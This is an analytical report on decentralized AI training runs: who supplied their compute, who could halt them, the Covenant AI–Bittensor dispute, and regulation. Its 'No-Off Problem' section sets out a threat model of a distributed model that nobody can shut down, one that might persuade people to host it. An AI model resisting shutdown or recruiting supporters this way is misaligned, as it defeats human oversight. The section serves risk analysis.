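INTELLECT-2 can arguably be called permissionless training because anyone with a suitable machine could become a worker, workers supplied about four-fifths of the compute, and the trainers would have had no training data without the workers' answers. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, the model's download page, describes a run on "permissionless GPU resources contributed by the community".

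But only INTELLECT-2's trusted trainers changed the weights. Workers sent in text and scores, and Prime Intellect's machines used these to compute the updates. Covenant-72B miners, by contrast, submitted updates to the model directly. Gensyn's RL Swarm leaves much more of the training to outsiders, since each participant trains its own model.

The validators' checks also support the view that the outsiders were suppliers. They were meant to verify that Prime Intellect's model could have written each answer and that Prime Intellect's software had chosen the problem. The better such checks work, the less it matters who the contributor is, and with perfect checks a stranger's GPU would be interchangeable with a rented one. INTELLECT-3 came close to testing this, because Prime Intellect moved the rollouts to 44 servers in its own cluster and kept the rest of the process much as it was. The contributors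 could not have replaced the trainers so easily, because four 3090s can generate answers with a 32-billion-parameter model but have less than a fifth of the memory needed to train it.

"Permissionless" is therefore accurate for the rollouts but misleading for the training run as a whole. Prime Intellect may have recognized this. Its technical report describes a swarm of "permissionless compute contributors", but an otherwise almost identical sentence in its *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) has only "compute contributors" and describes the training as "globally distributed".

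## Participation logs from runs that used volunteers' and home GPUs

In INTELLECT-2, strangers' machines generated answers while Prime Intellect's machines did the training. In a few other runs, volunteers helped train the model, some of them on gaming graphics cards. These runs come closest to the popular picture of decentralized training, though much of their hardware was also in data centers and the organisers supplied a large part of it. Some organisers published detailed records of who took part.

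### Forty volunteers for a Bengali model

In 2021, researchers from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities asked volunteers to help train sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40 volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, contributed time on 91 devices. Between 15 and 35 devices were usually active at once, and training took eight days.

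Every device held a full copy of sahajBERT and worked at its own pace. Once the group had processed 4,096 examples, the devices averaged their gradients and took one step together. Holding a full copy was easy because the model reused the weights of a single layer at every layer, so it had only 17 million parameters, or about 270 MB at 16 bytes each. On a test of sorting Bengali news articles, sahajBERT scored 92.0%, against 90.1% for XLM-R, which had 560 million parameters and trained on five hundred data-center GPUs. XLM-R did slightly better at recognising names.

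Most of the 91 devices were probably in data centers rather than volunteers' homes. The forum post calling for volunteers, *Collaborative Training Experiment of an Albert Model for Bengali*, asked only for an account with Google Colab, which provides free use of GPUs in Google's data centers for limited periods. On launch day, the organisers sent links to Colab and to Kaggle, a similar service, and told people with their own GPUs to wait until that option was ready. Each volunteer could run one session on each service at a time, so forty people using both would have accounted for 80 devices, close to the total of 91. Volunteers could also get the code for training on their own computers, but Diskin and colleagues do not report how many used it.

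The organisers added 16 rented cloud servers, each with one T4, a cheap data-center GPU. In their cost comparison, Diskin and colleagues treat 16 T4s as roughly equal to eight V100s, and the whole run was 1.8 times as fast as eight V100s. If the T4s ran throughout, they did about 56% of the work (1/1.8).

The volunteers' log supports this estimate. Neuropark's *sahajBERT*, the model's download page, lists the time contributed by each of 40 accounts, which adds up to 2,421 hours, or an average of 12.6 devices over eight days. Sixteen T4s running for those eight days would have added 3,072 hours, again 56% of the combined total. The T4s' true share may have been lower, because the organisers rented them on terms that let the cloud company interrupt them.

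The log also shows how unevenly the volunteers contributed:

| Accounts | Hours | Share of volunteers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Top 6 | 1,244 | 51% |
| Next 4 | 440 | 18% |
| Next 20 | 713 | 29% |
| Last 10 | 24 | 1% |

At least five of the accounts, which together contributed 13% of the hours, match the names of the paper's authors. Two others, "Priyadarshan" and "priyadarshan", differ only in a capital letter and may belong to the same person, which would make 39 volunteers instead of 40. Moderators admitted only usernames on an approved list to keep out bots and attackers.

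The researchers then trained a larger version with 72.5 million parameters. Fourteen volunteers finished it in 22 days, using free cloud GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips). In *Collaborative Training Experiment Round 2 with Yandex and HuggingFace*, apparently the call for this run, the organisers had asked for home desktops with at least 6 GB of GPU memory and an upload speed of 30 megabits per second.

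Diskin and colleagues estimate that eight V100s cost $16,898 a month at ordinary cloud prices, while a volunteer run of similar speed costs the organiser only $257 for four small servers without GPUs. A volunteer with a GPU at home would pay $9 to $30 a month for electricity and internet. When volunteers used Colab or Kaggle, Google bore most of the cost instead.

### Training Transformers Together

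Many of the same researchers ran a larger demonstration for the AI conference NeurIPS in late 2021. *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, an image generator similar to OpenAI's DALL-E. It needed as much computation as a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but its layers shared weights, so each participant held only about 140 million parameters. The run lasted two and a half months and completed about 80% of its planned steps.

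Besides the authors, 37 volunteers took part for at least ten minutes. They could use their own Nvidia GPU, Colab or Kaggle. The organisers explain on the project's website, Training Transformers Together, that they designed the run for GPUs with 8 to 12 GB of memory, which many gaming cards had. They also asked people not to use several accounts at once. Colab and Kaggle limit each account's free GPU time, so a second account could provide a second free GPU, which gave some people a reason to appear in the log more than once even without payment.

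Max Ryabinin, who led the research behind sahajBERT, put the method's limit at about 1 billion parameters in BigDATAwire's *An All-Volunteer Deep Learning Army* (2021). He hoped to eventually reach the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Neither size was realistic on small GPUs while each GPU had to hold the entire model.

### Splitting one model among many GPUs

Pluralis Research removed that requirement by giving each machine one slice of the model, an approach that Fortune (2025) contrasted with most other attempts. In the version that Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe, training works as follows:

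1. The operator cuts the model into stages, each made up of one or more consecutive layers. Each GPU holds one stage, and several GPUs hold copies of the same stage.
2. A coordinating program sends a passage of text to a GPU in the first stage. Pluralis calls this program a "trainer", but it holds no weights and needs no GPU.
3. The GPU runs its layers and returns the activations. The program passes them to a GPU in the next stage, and so on until the last stage measures the error.
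4. The program goes back through the same GPUs in reverse order, and each computes the gradient for its own layers.
5. When a stage has processed enough text, its GPUs update their weights. Every so often they average a small part of the weights with one another, so that the copies do not drift apart.

A full copy of a model with 7.5 billion parameters takes 120 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin puts the data for one of the model's layers at 2.4 GB, which fits easily on a gaming GPU.

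The drawback is that activations must now cross the internet between every two stages. For a passage of 4,096 tokens and a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, the activations come to

4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes = 67 MB.

At 100 megabits per second, sending them takes over five seconds. Snewin calculates that a single pass through the model would take about three minutes if each of 32 layers were on a different machine. Training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

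Pluralis builds the compression into the model. Its researchers restrict the layers so that their outputs always lie in a small shared subspace and can be reconstructed from far fewer numbers. In a 2026 model, about 51 numbers per token stood in for 5,120, a hundredfold reduction. The compression loses no information because those 51 numbers can express any output the layers can produce. In Snewin's example, it cuts the three minutes to under two seconds. The restriction could in principle make the model worse, but Snewin reports that at 8 billion parameters it performs similarly to an ordinary design.

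### Node0: 1,700 GPUs and the output of three

Pluralis held its first public run of this kind in September 2025, training a 7.5-billion-parameter model called Node0-7.5B. The software's introduction, *node0*, lists a consumer GPU with 16 GB of memory as the minimum. The run lasted a little over three weeks and covered about 36 billion tokens. That is about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual rule of thumb for a well-trained model, so the run was mainly a test of the system.

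Snewin gives two very different figures for its size: "over 1.7k" consumer-grade GPUs, and 303 active participants. The larger figure can't be the number of GPUs at work at any one time. The run took

6 × 7.5 billion × 36.6 billion = 1.6 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 9 × 10¹⁴ a second over three weeks. Two or three H100s at INTELLECT-1's efficiency could have kept up with that, and one rented server with eight H100s would have finished in six days for about $1,700. If 1,700 RTX 3090s had run throughout, they would have achieved 1.5% of their rated speed. More likely, the figure includes every GPU that ever connected, many of them briefly.

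Most of the 303 participants also contributed little compute. Snewin reports that 78 of them contributed more than one exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) each. A 3090 could do that in eight hours at its full rated speed, or in a day or two at realistic efficiency. The other 225 together did at most 225 × 10¹⁸ operations, a seventh of the total, and the rest came from the 78 and whatever machines Pluralis contributed.

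A "consumer-grade" GPU was not necessarily in someone's home. Spheron's *Pluralis Node0-7.5B* explains how to join the run from a rented machine with an RTX 4090, A100 or H100. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the company's runs as using a mixture of home GPUs, servers from large cloud companies and machines from small operators on GPU marketplaces. Many participants in Node0 had connections slower than 100 megabits per second, which is better evidence of home users than the type of GPU.

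Nodes needed permission from software called the Authorizer, which at this stage checked that their code was unaltered. Other supporting machines connected new nodes to the network and recorded its condition. Snewin doesn't name the owner of these machines, but it was almost certainly Pluralis.

### Pluralis-8B: mostly the company's own machines

In May 2026 Pluralis began a much larger run. Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. They say the run used 330 contributor nodes, "predominantly consumer GPUs", alongside "a small set of operator nodes".

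Pluralis may have operated few nodes, but on one day in May its public dashboard for the run showed that they had 92% of the computing power, while contributors' nodes had 8%. Based on the GPUs' rated speeds, Pluralis had the equivalent of about 26 H100s, and all the contributors together had the equivalent of two or three.

The snapshot seems to come from early in the run, before any benchmark results, and contributors may have supplied more later. The dashboard showed a combined rated speed of 28,400 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations a second). Avraham and colleagues report an average throughput of about 170,000 tokens a second and an efficiency of 4.2 tokens a second per teraFLOPS, which implies an average of about 40,000 teraFLOPS over the whole run. If Pluralis kept the same machines and contributors accounted for all the growth, their share would have averaged about 35%. It could have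 been higher only if Pluralis withdrew machines as contributors arrived.

Pluralis also reserved some jobs for its own machines. It split the model into seven stages and opened only the middle five to contributors. It ran the first and last stages and all the coordinating programs itself. In the middle stages, contributors sent in their weights, but only Pluralis's machines averaged them. The company had good reason for this, since a volunteer who left during averaging would have spoiled part of the result for everyone. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "this run was not decentralized".

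Pluralis had the whole model, because it had machines in every stage and stored the saved copies that newcomers downloaded. The claim that no single party ever has the full weights was true only of the contributors.

Anyone could ask to join, and the Authorizer accepted or rejected requests automatically. After testing, Pluralis set the minimum connection at 200 megabits per second, with a round trip of at most 80 milliseconds. Its tests used equal upload and download speeds. If the minimum also applied to uploads, most homes would have failed it, because Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. The run trained on fourteen times as much text as Node0 but was probably harder to join from home.

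### Accounts, nodes and machines at work

The reported size of these runs depends heavily on what the operator counts. The 330 nodes in Pluralis-8B are the total over 40 days, and one account could have several nodes. Avraham and colleagues also record 669 arrivals and 607 departures. If those figures cover every machine, about 60 were still connected at the end, close to the 61 on the dashboard in May. The average contributor node joined about twice, so counting arrivals instead of nodes would have roughly doubled the run's apparent size.

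Token rewards can inflate the counts further by encouraging one owner to open several accounts, as in Covenant-72B. Pluralis instead ranks contributors on a public leaderboard, which gives a person with ten GPUs a reason to keep them under one name. Like Pluralis, IOTA, a network run by the company Macrocosmos, splits a model among its participants, but it runs on Bittensor and pays them in tokens, so its account numbers can be inflated in the same way as Covenant-72B's. A count of nodes in Gensyn's RL Swarm covers many separate models and doesn't show how much computing went into any one of them.

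### How the volunteer runs compare in size

The number of operations is harder to inflate. For most of these runs it is six times the parameters times the tokens. For sahajBERT, which reused its weights, the speed comparison with eight V100s gives an upper limit. (Borzunov and colleagues do not give the amount of text and images their model processed, so it is missing here.)

| Run | Main hardware | Operations | Compared with INTELLECT-1 |
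|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT, 2021 | Free and rented cloud GPUs | Under 1.2 × 10²¹ | Under 2% |
| Node0-7.5B, 2025 | Consumer and rented GPUs | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3% |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Pluralis's own machines | 2.6 × 10²² | 43% |
| Pluralis-13B, 2026 | Mixed | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 8% |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Rented servers | 6 × 10²² | 100% |
| Covenant-72B, 2025–26 | Servers with about eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 800% |

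Contributors to Pluralis-8B supplied between 8% and 35% of the run's computing power, or perhaps 2 to 9 × 10²¹ operations. That is at most a sixth of the operations used to train INTELLECT-1 and a fiftieth of those used to train Covenant-72B. An unknown part of the contributors' share came from rented machines.

### Can home GPUs train only small models?

Pluralis argued in *Decentralized Training Looms*, written before its public runs, that home GPUs can train larger models than the table might suggest. One layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB in 16-bit form, and software can divide a layer that is too large for one device. Optimizer data and gradients raise the 2 GB to about 14 GB, which is tight on a 16 GB card but fits comfortably on a 24 GB one. Pluralis-8B also kept the optimizer data in ordinary system memory, which leaves more room on the GPU. Memory therefore no longer rules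 out training a 70-billion-parameter model on home GPUs.

Bandwidth should also matter less as models grow. Avraham and colleagues point out that doubling the number of values a model uses per token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation within them, so each GPU does twice as much calculation for every byte it sends. But a larger model may need more stages, and every boundary between stages adds a delay. In Pluralis-8B, each stage sent its activations back to the coordinating program. In September 2026, Pluralis-13B tested sending them directly from one GPU to the next, in a run of only 62 billion tokens.

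Falling hardware costs are a weaker argument, because data-center GPUs are improving too. Pluralis compared Apple's M3 Max laptop chip, which has up to 128 GB of memory, with the 80 GB H100. The company described the M3 Max's memory as only marginally slower, although by its own figures the H100's is eight times faster.

What home GPUs still lack is numbers. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs

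6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ operations,

That is 23 times as many as Pluralis-8B. At that run's pace, training would take two and a half years with Pluralis's machines included. With only the contributors' machines, it would take 31 years if their share was 8%, and about seven years if it was 35%.

Enough home computers exist to train several such models. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, at its peak in 2020, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Even a fifth of that, roughly the efficiency on Pluralis's dashboard, would be enough. But Folding@home reached that peak because hundreds of thousands of people joined to support COVID-19 research. Gensyn notes that volunteers bear all the costs, which limits how far such projects can grow. Pluralis hopes to attract people with a share in the finished model, which would keep its value only if nobody could copy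 the full weights. Pluralis-8B did not test this, since the company had all the weights.

Home machines are better suited to generating data. Gensyn cites Leela Zero, a Go program for which volunteers' computers played over ten million games between 2017 and 2021. Language models can be trained in a similar way. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a reinforcement learning run in which 14 Macs in four countries, including his own MacBook, generated the rollouts for an 8.3-billion-parameter model, while a single B200 did all the training. The model's score on a biomedical question-answering test rose from 29% to 63%.

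By late 2026, Pluralis had shown that splitting and compression work over the internet for a model with 8.6 billion parameters, with consumer GPUs supplying part of the compute. None of these runs had trained a model that large to a competitive standard mainly on machines in people's homes.

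## Who could stop a run: system designs and the Bittensor dispute

Pluralis could have ended the Pluralis-8B run at any time, because it ran the first and last stages of the model on its own machines. Other operators and their supporters have said or implied that nobody had such power over their runs. Nous Research wrote that coordination on the Solana blockchain makes Psyche "fault-tolerant and censorship-resistant". TAO Daily described the Covenant72B run as having "no single owner, and no gatekeeping" in *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*.

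No record exists of an outsider trying to shut down any of these runs, so the evidence about who could stop one is indirect. The operators' design documents show which companies and programs each run relied on. A public dispute in April 2026 between Covenant AI and a Bittensor co-founder shows what happened when one of those relationships broke down.

### Who held each role

| Role | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience on Psyche | Covenant-72B |
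|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Prime Intellect's marketplace and private network | Nous Research's whitelist | Open to anyone who paid Bittensor's fee |
| Training code and settings | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
| List of active nodes | Master key-value store | Coordinator program on Solana | Bittensor blockchain |
| Choice of updates | None, all nodes counted | None by quality | One main validator |
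| Connections | Tailscale | Direct links, with relays as a fallback | None between nodes |
| Storage during the run | The nodes | Hugging Face or the nodes | Contributors' Cloudflare accounts |
| Payment | None | None through the network | Bittensor tokens |
| Publication of weights | Prime Intellect, on Hugging Face | Psyche Foundation, on Hugging Face | Covenant AI, on Hugging Face |

INTELLECT-1's nodes communicated over Tailscale, a commercial service for setting up virtual private networks. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that their communication software required every machine to be reachable on a private network. The network's administrator, presumably Prime Intellect, decided which machines belonged to it. Each node also sent a signal every two seconds to the master key-value store, a small database that tracked which nodes were present. The system removed any node that sent no signal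 for six seconds. New nodes copied the model from a node already in the run, so INTELLECT-1 needed no storage company to bring them in.

Psyche gives the key-value store's job to the coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain. The coordinator keeps the list of participants, supplies the random numbers that determine which data each one trains on, and moves the run from one phase to the next. It also removes nodes that others report as unresponsive. New nodes can download the model from Hugging Face or get its layers from other nodes. Nodes connect through Iroh, open networking software that identifies each machine by a cryptographic key instead of an internet address. Nous Research says about 90% of connections are direct and the rest go through relay servers. As designed, Psyche is the least centralized of the three systems.

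The owner of a Solana program can usually replace it with a new version, unless they have given up the key that allows this. In its description of Psyche, Nous does not say who holds that key for the coordinator.

In Covenant-72B, the nodes exchanged everything through online storage instead of connecting to each other. Lidin and colleagues explain that each participant had its own storage account at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare therefore hosted all the accounts, although about two dozen separate parties controlled them.

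### Which losses would have ended a run

Most of these services would have been easy to replace. Tailscale is built on WireGuard, which is free software, and a competent team could set up another private network in hours. Prime Intellect could have restarted the key-value store on another server. Hugging Face mattered mainly for distributing the model, which many other websites can do.

Replacing Cloudflare would have taken longer. Other companies sell the same kind of storage, but Covenant AI would have had to change the software, and every participant would have needed a new account. If that had taken a day, the run would have lost only about 68 of its roughly 5,500 rounds. Losing Solana would have been worse for Psyche because the coordinator's code is written for that blockchain. Nous might have needed weeks to move the code elsewhere, but could presumably have coordinated the nodes from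 an ordinary server in the meantime.

It is harder to say whether the main validator in Covenant-72B could have stopped the run. Without that validator, the participants would not have known which updates to apply, but another validator on the subnet could have taken over if its owner had the right software, a recent copy of the model and enough staked tokens.

None of these failures would have destroyed the model, because every node in all three runs held a complete copy. If Prime Intellect had disappeared halfway through INTELLECT-1, any contributor with enough machines could have saved the weights and kept training. This is an advantage over a run in one building, where a fire or a court order could make the only copy inaccessible.

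The operator and the miners' rewards would have been harder to replace than Cloudflare. Covenant-72B's miners could have waited out a day without Cloudflare, but few would have kept paying for servers through weeks without rewards.

Nous Research, the operator of Consilience, stopped that run, one of the three, after 5 to 12.5% of the planned tokens. Nous's phrase "no human intermediary" may accurately describe how work was assigned from one step to the next, but people at Nous decided when the run was finished. No group of contributors appears to have continued it.

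### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI founder Sam Dare announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Besides Templar, the company ran two subnets there: Basilica, a rental platform, and Grail, which was for reinforcement learning. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), Dare wrote that Bittensor had promised its users that no single entity controlled the network, and called that promise "a lie".

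Dare's main complaint was about the "triumvirate", three people who jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor's software. Bittensor presents this as shared governance. Dare called it "decentralization theatre" and said co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of four specific actions against Covenant AI. Steeves responded to these accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

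| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | Common ground |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no ability to do so, but he sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affects payments as any sale does | Steeves sold tokens |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability | There was a restriction |
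| He "deprecated" Covenant AI's infrastructure, or declared it obsolete | Dare had deprecated his own channels, and the claim about infrastructure was unclear | None |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Steeves sold tokens |

Steeves did not respond to the broader claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

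The disagreement about payments may be partly about wording. Since February 2025, each Bittensor subnet has had its own token, which people trade for TAO, the network's main currency. The market for these tokens determines how much newly created TAO each subnet receives, so a subnet's income falls when a large holder sells. Steeves could therefore have reduced Covenant AI's income without any special access, by selling a large holding of its tokens. Dare might call that a suspension, even if Steeves could truthfully say he had no direct way to suspend payments.

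But a sale as small as the one Steeves described should not have cut the payments to zero. Bittensor's public records should show how far the payments fell and whether they fell after his sales or after a change to the software. The press coverage does not include these figures, so the allegation remains unresolved.

TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports transfers of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, together worth about $10 million, from Dare's sale of his subnet tokens within hours of the announcement. The transfers show that he cashed out, but not whether he left on principle, for the money or both. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and later to about $262, a total drop of 22%. The subnets' own tokens fell further, with Grail's down 67% at its lowest, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*.

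The dispute did not interrupt the Covenant-72B run, which had finished by March. The model's weights were already public under a licence that lets anyone use them. Steeves said he sold partly because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' rewards. A cut in payments at that point would mostly have affected the validators and Covenant AI, which received 18% as the subnets' owner. The dispute therefore tested whether an operator on Bittensor could rely on its funding and standing in the network, rather than whether someone could halt training in progress.

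The miners' pay was so close to their rent that a two-thirds fall in the subnet's token during the Covenant-72B run would have left most of them losing money. Either man could have caused a sharp fall by selling.

Covenant AI and Bittensor's leadership were also more closely tied than an operator and a neutral payment network would be. Steeves co-wrote the paper that introduced Gauntlet, the scoring software. TAO Daily quotes Fish, the pseudonymous owner of another subnet, as saying that Steeves built the first versions of Templar and Grail, gave Dare startup money and handed over Templar's owner key for free. Fish was defending Steeves, but the account also supports Dare's view that much on Bittensor depended on one person.

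### Subnet 3 after the exit

BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, wrote that miners restarted all three subnets from open-source code "without a central operator" and that this arguably proved the network's decentralization. But TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that Steeves, a central figure in the network, rebuilt Subnet 3 himself from scratch within four days, under the name Teutonic and with a different training method.

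Dare still held the subnet's owner key at the time, and Steeves warned people not to buy its token because Dare might drain the money. Yet Steeves could replace what the subnet did without the key, presumably because validators determine which miners get paid and enough of them adopted his software. An owner key on Bittensor therefore brings income and some control over settings, but holders of large stakes can apparently redirect a subnet's work without the owner's consent.

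In Teutonic, each miner takes the current best model, called the king, and trains it further alone instead of averaging updates with other miners. A validator then tests this challenger and the king on the same text. If the challenger is better by a set margin, it becomes the new king and its owner collects all the miners' rewards until another model beats it. Steeves argued that Templar had been too limited because it forced everybody onto the same hardware, while Teutonic lets miners use any machine, data or method.

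He also wrote, "We are going to train 1 Trillion," meaning a model with a trillion parameters, about fourteen times the size of Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz reported in April that the run would take place in mid-to-late May. A contest from June 2 to August 10 then produced Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters, less than 1% of the announced size. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* lists Steeves as the first author of the model's technical report. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* describes work on a 24-billion-parameter model.

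Teutonic-I is a good model for its size, averaging 62.3% on eleven tests against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. But it is weak evidence for pooled computing, because each improvement came from one miner working alone, and the work behind failed challenges went unused. Only 203 of the 2,163 challenges succeeded. A single well-equipped miner could have produced most of the successful ones, and Dendrite Holdings gives no breakdown by miner or hardware.

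Bittensor also changed its rules on ownership. Under the Conviction Mechanism, proposed on April 20, people lock up tokens for months or years and receive a score that counts towards votes and control of a subnet. The score falls over time unless they lock up more. BlockEden.xyz reports that Dare had reportedly drafted the proposal before he left. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that the upgrade later went live on the main network. The mechanism makes a sudden exit by an owner more costly and visible. It also gives more power to whoever can afford to lock up the most tokens, so its effect depends on how widely people hold them.

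### How concentrated Bittensor is

The best measurements come from Lui and Sun, whose daily records cover stake, the tokens that give a wallet its voting power, as well as rewards. They used three common measures:

- The Gini coefficient is 0 if every wallet has the same amount and approaches 1 if a single wallet has everything.
- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². Ten equal holders give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would be just as concentrated.
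- The top 1% share is the part that belongs to the richest hundredth of the wallets.

| Median across subnets | Stake, all wallets | Rewards, all wallets | Stake, validators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| HHI | 0.089 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Equivalent number of equal holders | 11 | 20 | 17 |
| Top 1% share | 90% | 24% | 66% |

In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of the wallets held 51% of the stake. Such a group could decide which miners get paid, because Bittensor combines validators' scores using a stake-weighted median. It could not shut down a miner's machine, but it could remove the miner's financial incentive to keep it running.

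Comparing all wallets exaggerates the Gini coefficient and the top 1% share, because most wallets belong to miners, who need little stake to do their work. The figures for validators alone are fairer, and they are still very high. Validators also hold stake for other people, who can move it elsewhere, so the tokens may have more owners than the table suggests, although each validator votes with all the stake it holds. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher.

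Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (about 0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance scores (0.1 to 0.3). They take this as a sign that Bittensor rewards wealth more than good work. But the correlation with stake could partly arise because miners who earn more tokens can stake more.

Concentration fell as subnets grew older and larger, which is the strongest point in the network's favour. But the data end the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, so they don't cover the system in which Covenant-72B ran or the one in which Dare and Steeves had their dispute. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for either. The distribution of stake among validators may have mattered less than usual for Covenant-72B, because a single validator chose the updates.

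### The No-Off Problem

Some researchers worry instead about a model that nobody can stop. Long (2024) sets out this argument in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. Long works at Pluralis and favours decentralized training, which makes the paper an unusually frank account of its main danger.

If a company's model turns out to be dangerous, a few people can cut the power to its servers. Long considers a model split into pieces held by thousands of independent owners. It would keep working as long as the remaining machines could hold all the pieces. To stop it, enough owners would have to withdraw at about the same time, and each would lose income. New owners could join to collect the income the others had given up, and a model good at persuading people might recruit them itself.

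Four conditions make this possible:

- The model is split among many machines, with spare copies of each piece.
- Independent owners control the machines and earn money from the model's use.
- Nobody can extract the full weights. Otherwise someone could run the model more cheaply in a data center, and the owners would have no income to keep them in the network.
- There is no master node that could stop the rest.

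Long thinks outsiders might still be able to halt training in an emergency by spending money to spoil the run, if the network checks only a sample of the work and fines people for bad contributions. If the network could check everything cheaply, that would no longer work, and the only option left might be to disrupt the physical communication lines.

Long nevertheless concludes that decentralized training would reduce the overall risk. The design and data of such a model would be public, and companies would have less reason to race one another. Many people would also have to agree before anyone could change the model for a harmful purpose. But a large group that has to agree before the model can change also has to agree before it can stop, and its members may have money at stake in both cases.

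No run so far has met the conditions:

| Condition | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model split among many owners | No | No | No | Partly |
| Owners earn from the model's use | No | No | No | No |
| Nobody has the full weights | No | No | No | No, Pluralis had them |
| No master node or operator in control | No | No | No | No |

Covenant-72B paid its contributors for training but not for use of the finished model, so they had no reason to keep their servers on after training ended. Pluralis-8B's design came closest because contributors held only parts of the model, but Pluralis itself had all of it.

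The runs were also much too small for the scenario. Like Jaghouar and colleagues, Long uses Bitcoin as the model for growth, and puts its average power use in 2022 at about 17 gigawatts. Covenant-72B's roughly 24 active servers would have drawn about 0.34 megawatts, one fifty-thousandth of Bitcoin's power use.

### How far the runs resisted censorship

Covenant-72B was arguably the hardest run to exclude individuals from. Covenant AI could not stop a stranger from registering, or from returning under another account. The main validator could have ignored particular accounts, but there is no evidence that it did so for any reason other than the quality of their work. Individuals were easier to exclude from INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, because the operators of those runs could refuse a machine outright.

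All three runs could probably have survived the loss of any one outside company if the operator wanted to continue, but none was designed to survive the operator choosing to stop or having to obey an order to stop. "Censorship-resistant" describes the blockchains better than the training. Nobody could easily have erased Psyche's list of participants or Covenant-72B's record of payments, but those records could not have kept the GPUs running.

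The finished models are harder to suppress than the runs were, because anyone could download the weights of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and neither Prime Intellect nor Covenant AI can recall the copies. The same would be true if one company had trained the models in a single building and published the weights.

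## What the supply record means for regulators

Once a company has published a model's weights, no government can recall the copies. A regulator who wants a say over such a model has to reach the people who train it, and the difficulty depends on who supplies the machines. A named company using two dozen servers in commercial data centers would be much easier to find and supervise than thousands of strangers with home computers.

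### What officials and researchers have said

Researchers and commentators say that AI regulation depends on training over the internet staying small. Epoch AI writes that "many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI" rely on this assumption, because governments can track a few giant sites more easily than thousands of scattered computers. It does not attribute the assumption to any particular government.

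Official texts address decentralized training indirectly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets part of the EU's AI Act. They cover the case in which "a collaborative or consortium" has several parties develop a model for it, and how to count the training compute of a model made by averaging several sets of weights. Both passages fit decentralized training well, though the Commission may not have had it in mind.

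The US Commerce Department has focused on who gets to use advanced chips. In November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced a rule on renting them remotely. The rule was meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

In spring 2025 Gressel, in *Decentralizing AI*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, asked how export rules could apply to a model trained on machines around the world. Gressel meant the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for moving certain chips and model weights between countries, and which the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. Gressel pictured developers pooling gaming GPUs, "but not the most advanced H100s". Controls on data-center chips would hardly affect runs like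 that, but INTELLECT-1 ran entirely on H100s, and Covenant AI expected its participants to have B200s.

Kryś and colleagues argued that training is harder to detect when it doesn't need one large building full of GPUs. Developers could also more easily avoid rules that apply above a certain amount of compute if they could divide a run into parts that each look small. Cloud companies would have to cooperate to notice this, and Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. They were unsure how likely anyone was to try dividing a run this way.

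They also worry that models could become harder to shut down. Even a model with public weights needs expensive hardware to serve many users, and most of that hardware is in data centers, where authorities can intervene. A network that trained and ran models entirely on its members' hardware could remove that option. Pooled compute could also spread powerful models to more groups, especially if the companies that now publish their weights stop doing so.

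Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good or bad overall. It could make power over AI less concentrated and let people train models on private data without handing the data over. They suggest asking how much danger it adds to what already exists, and think governments may not need to act if models trained this way stay well behind the best ones and defences improve.

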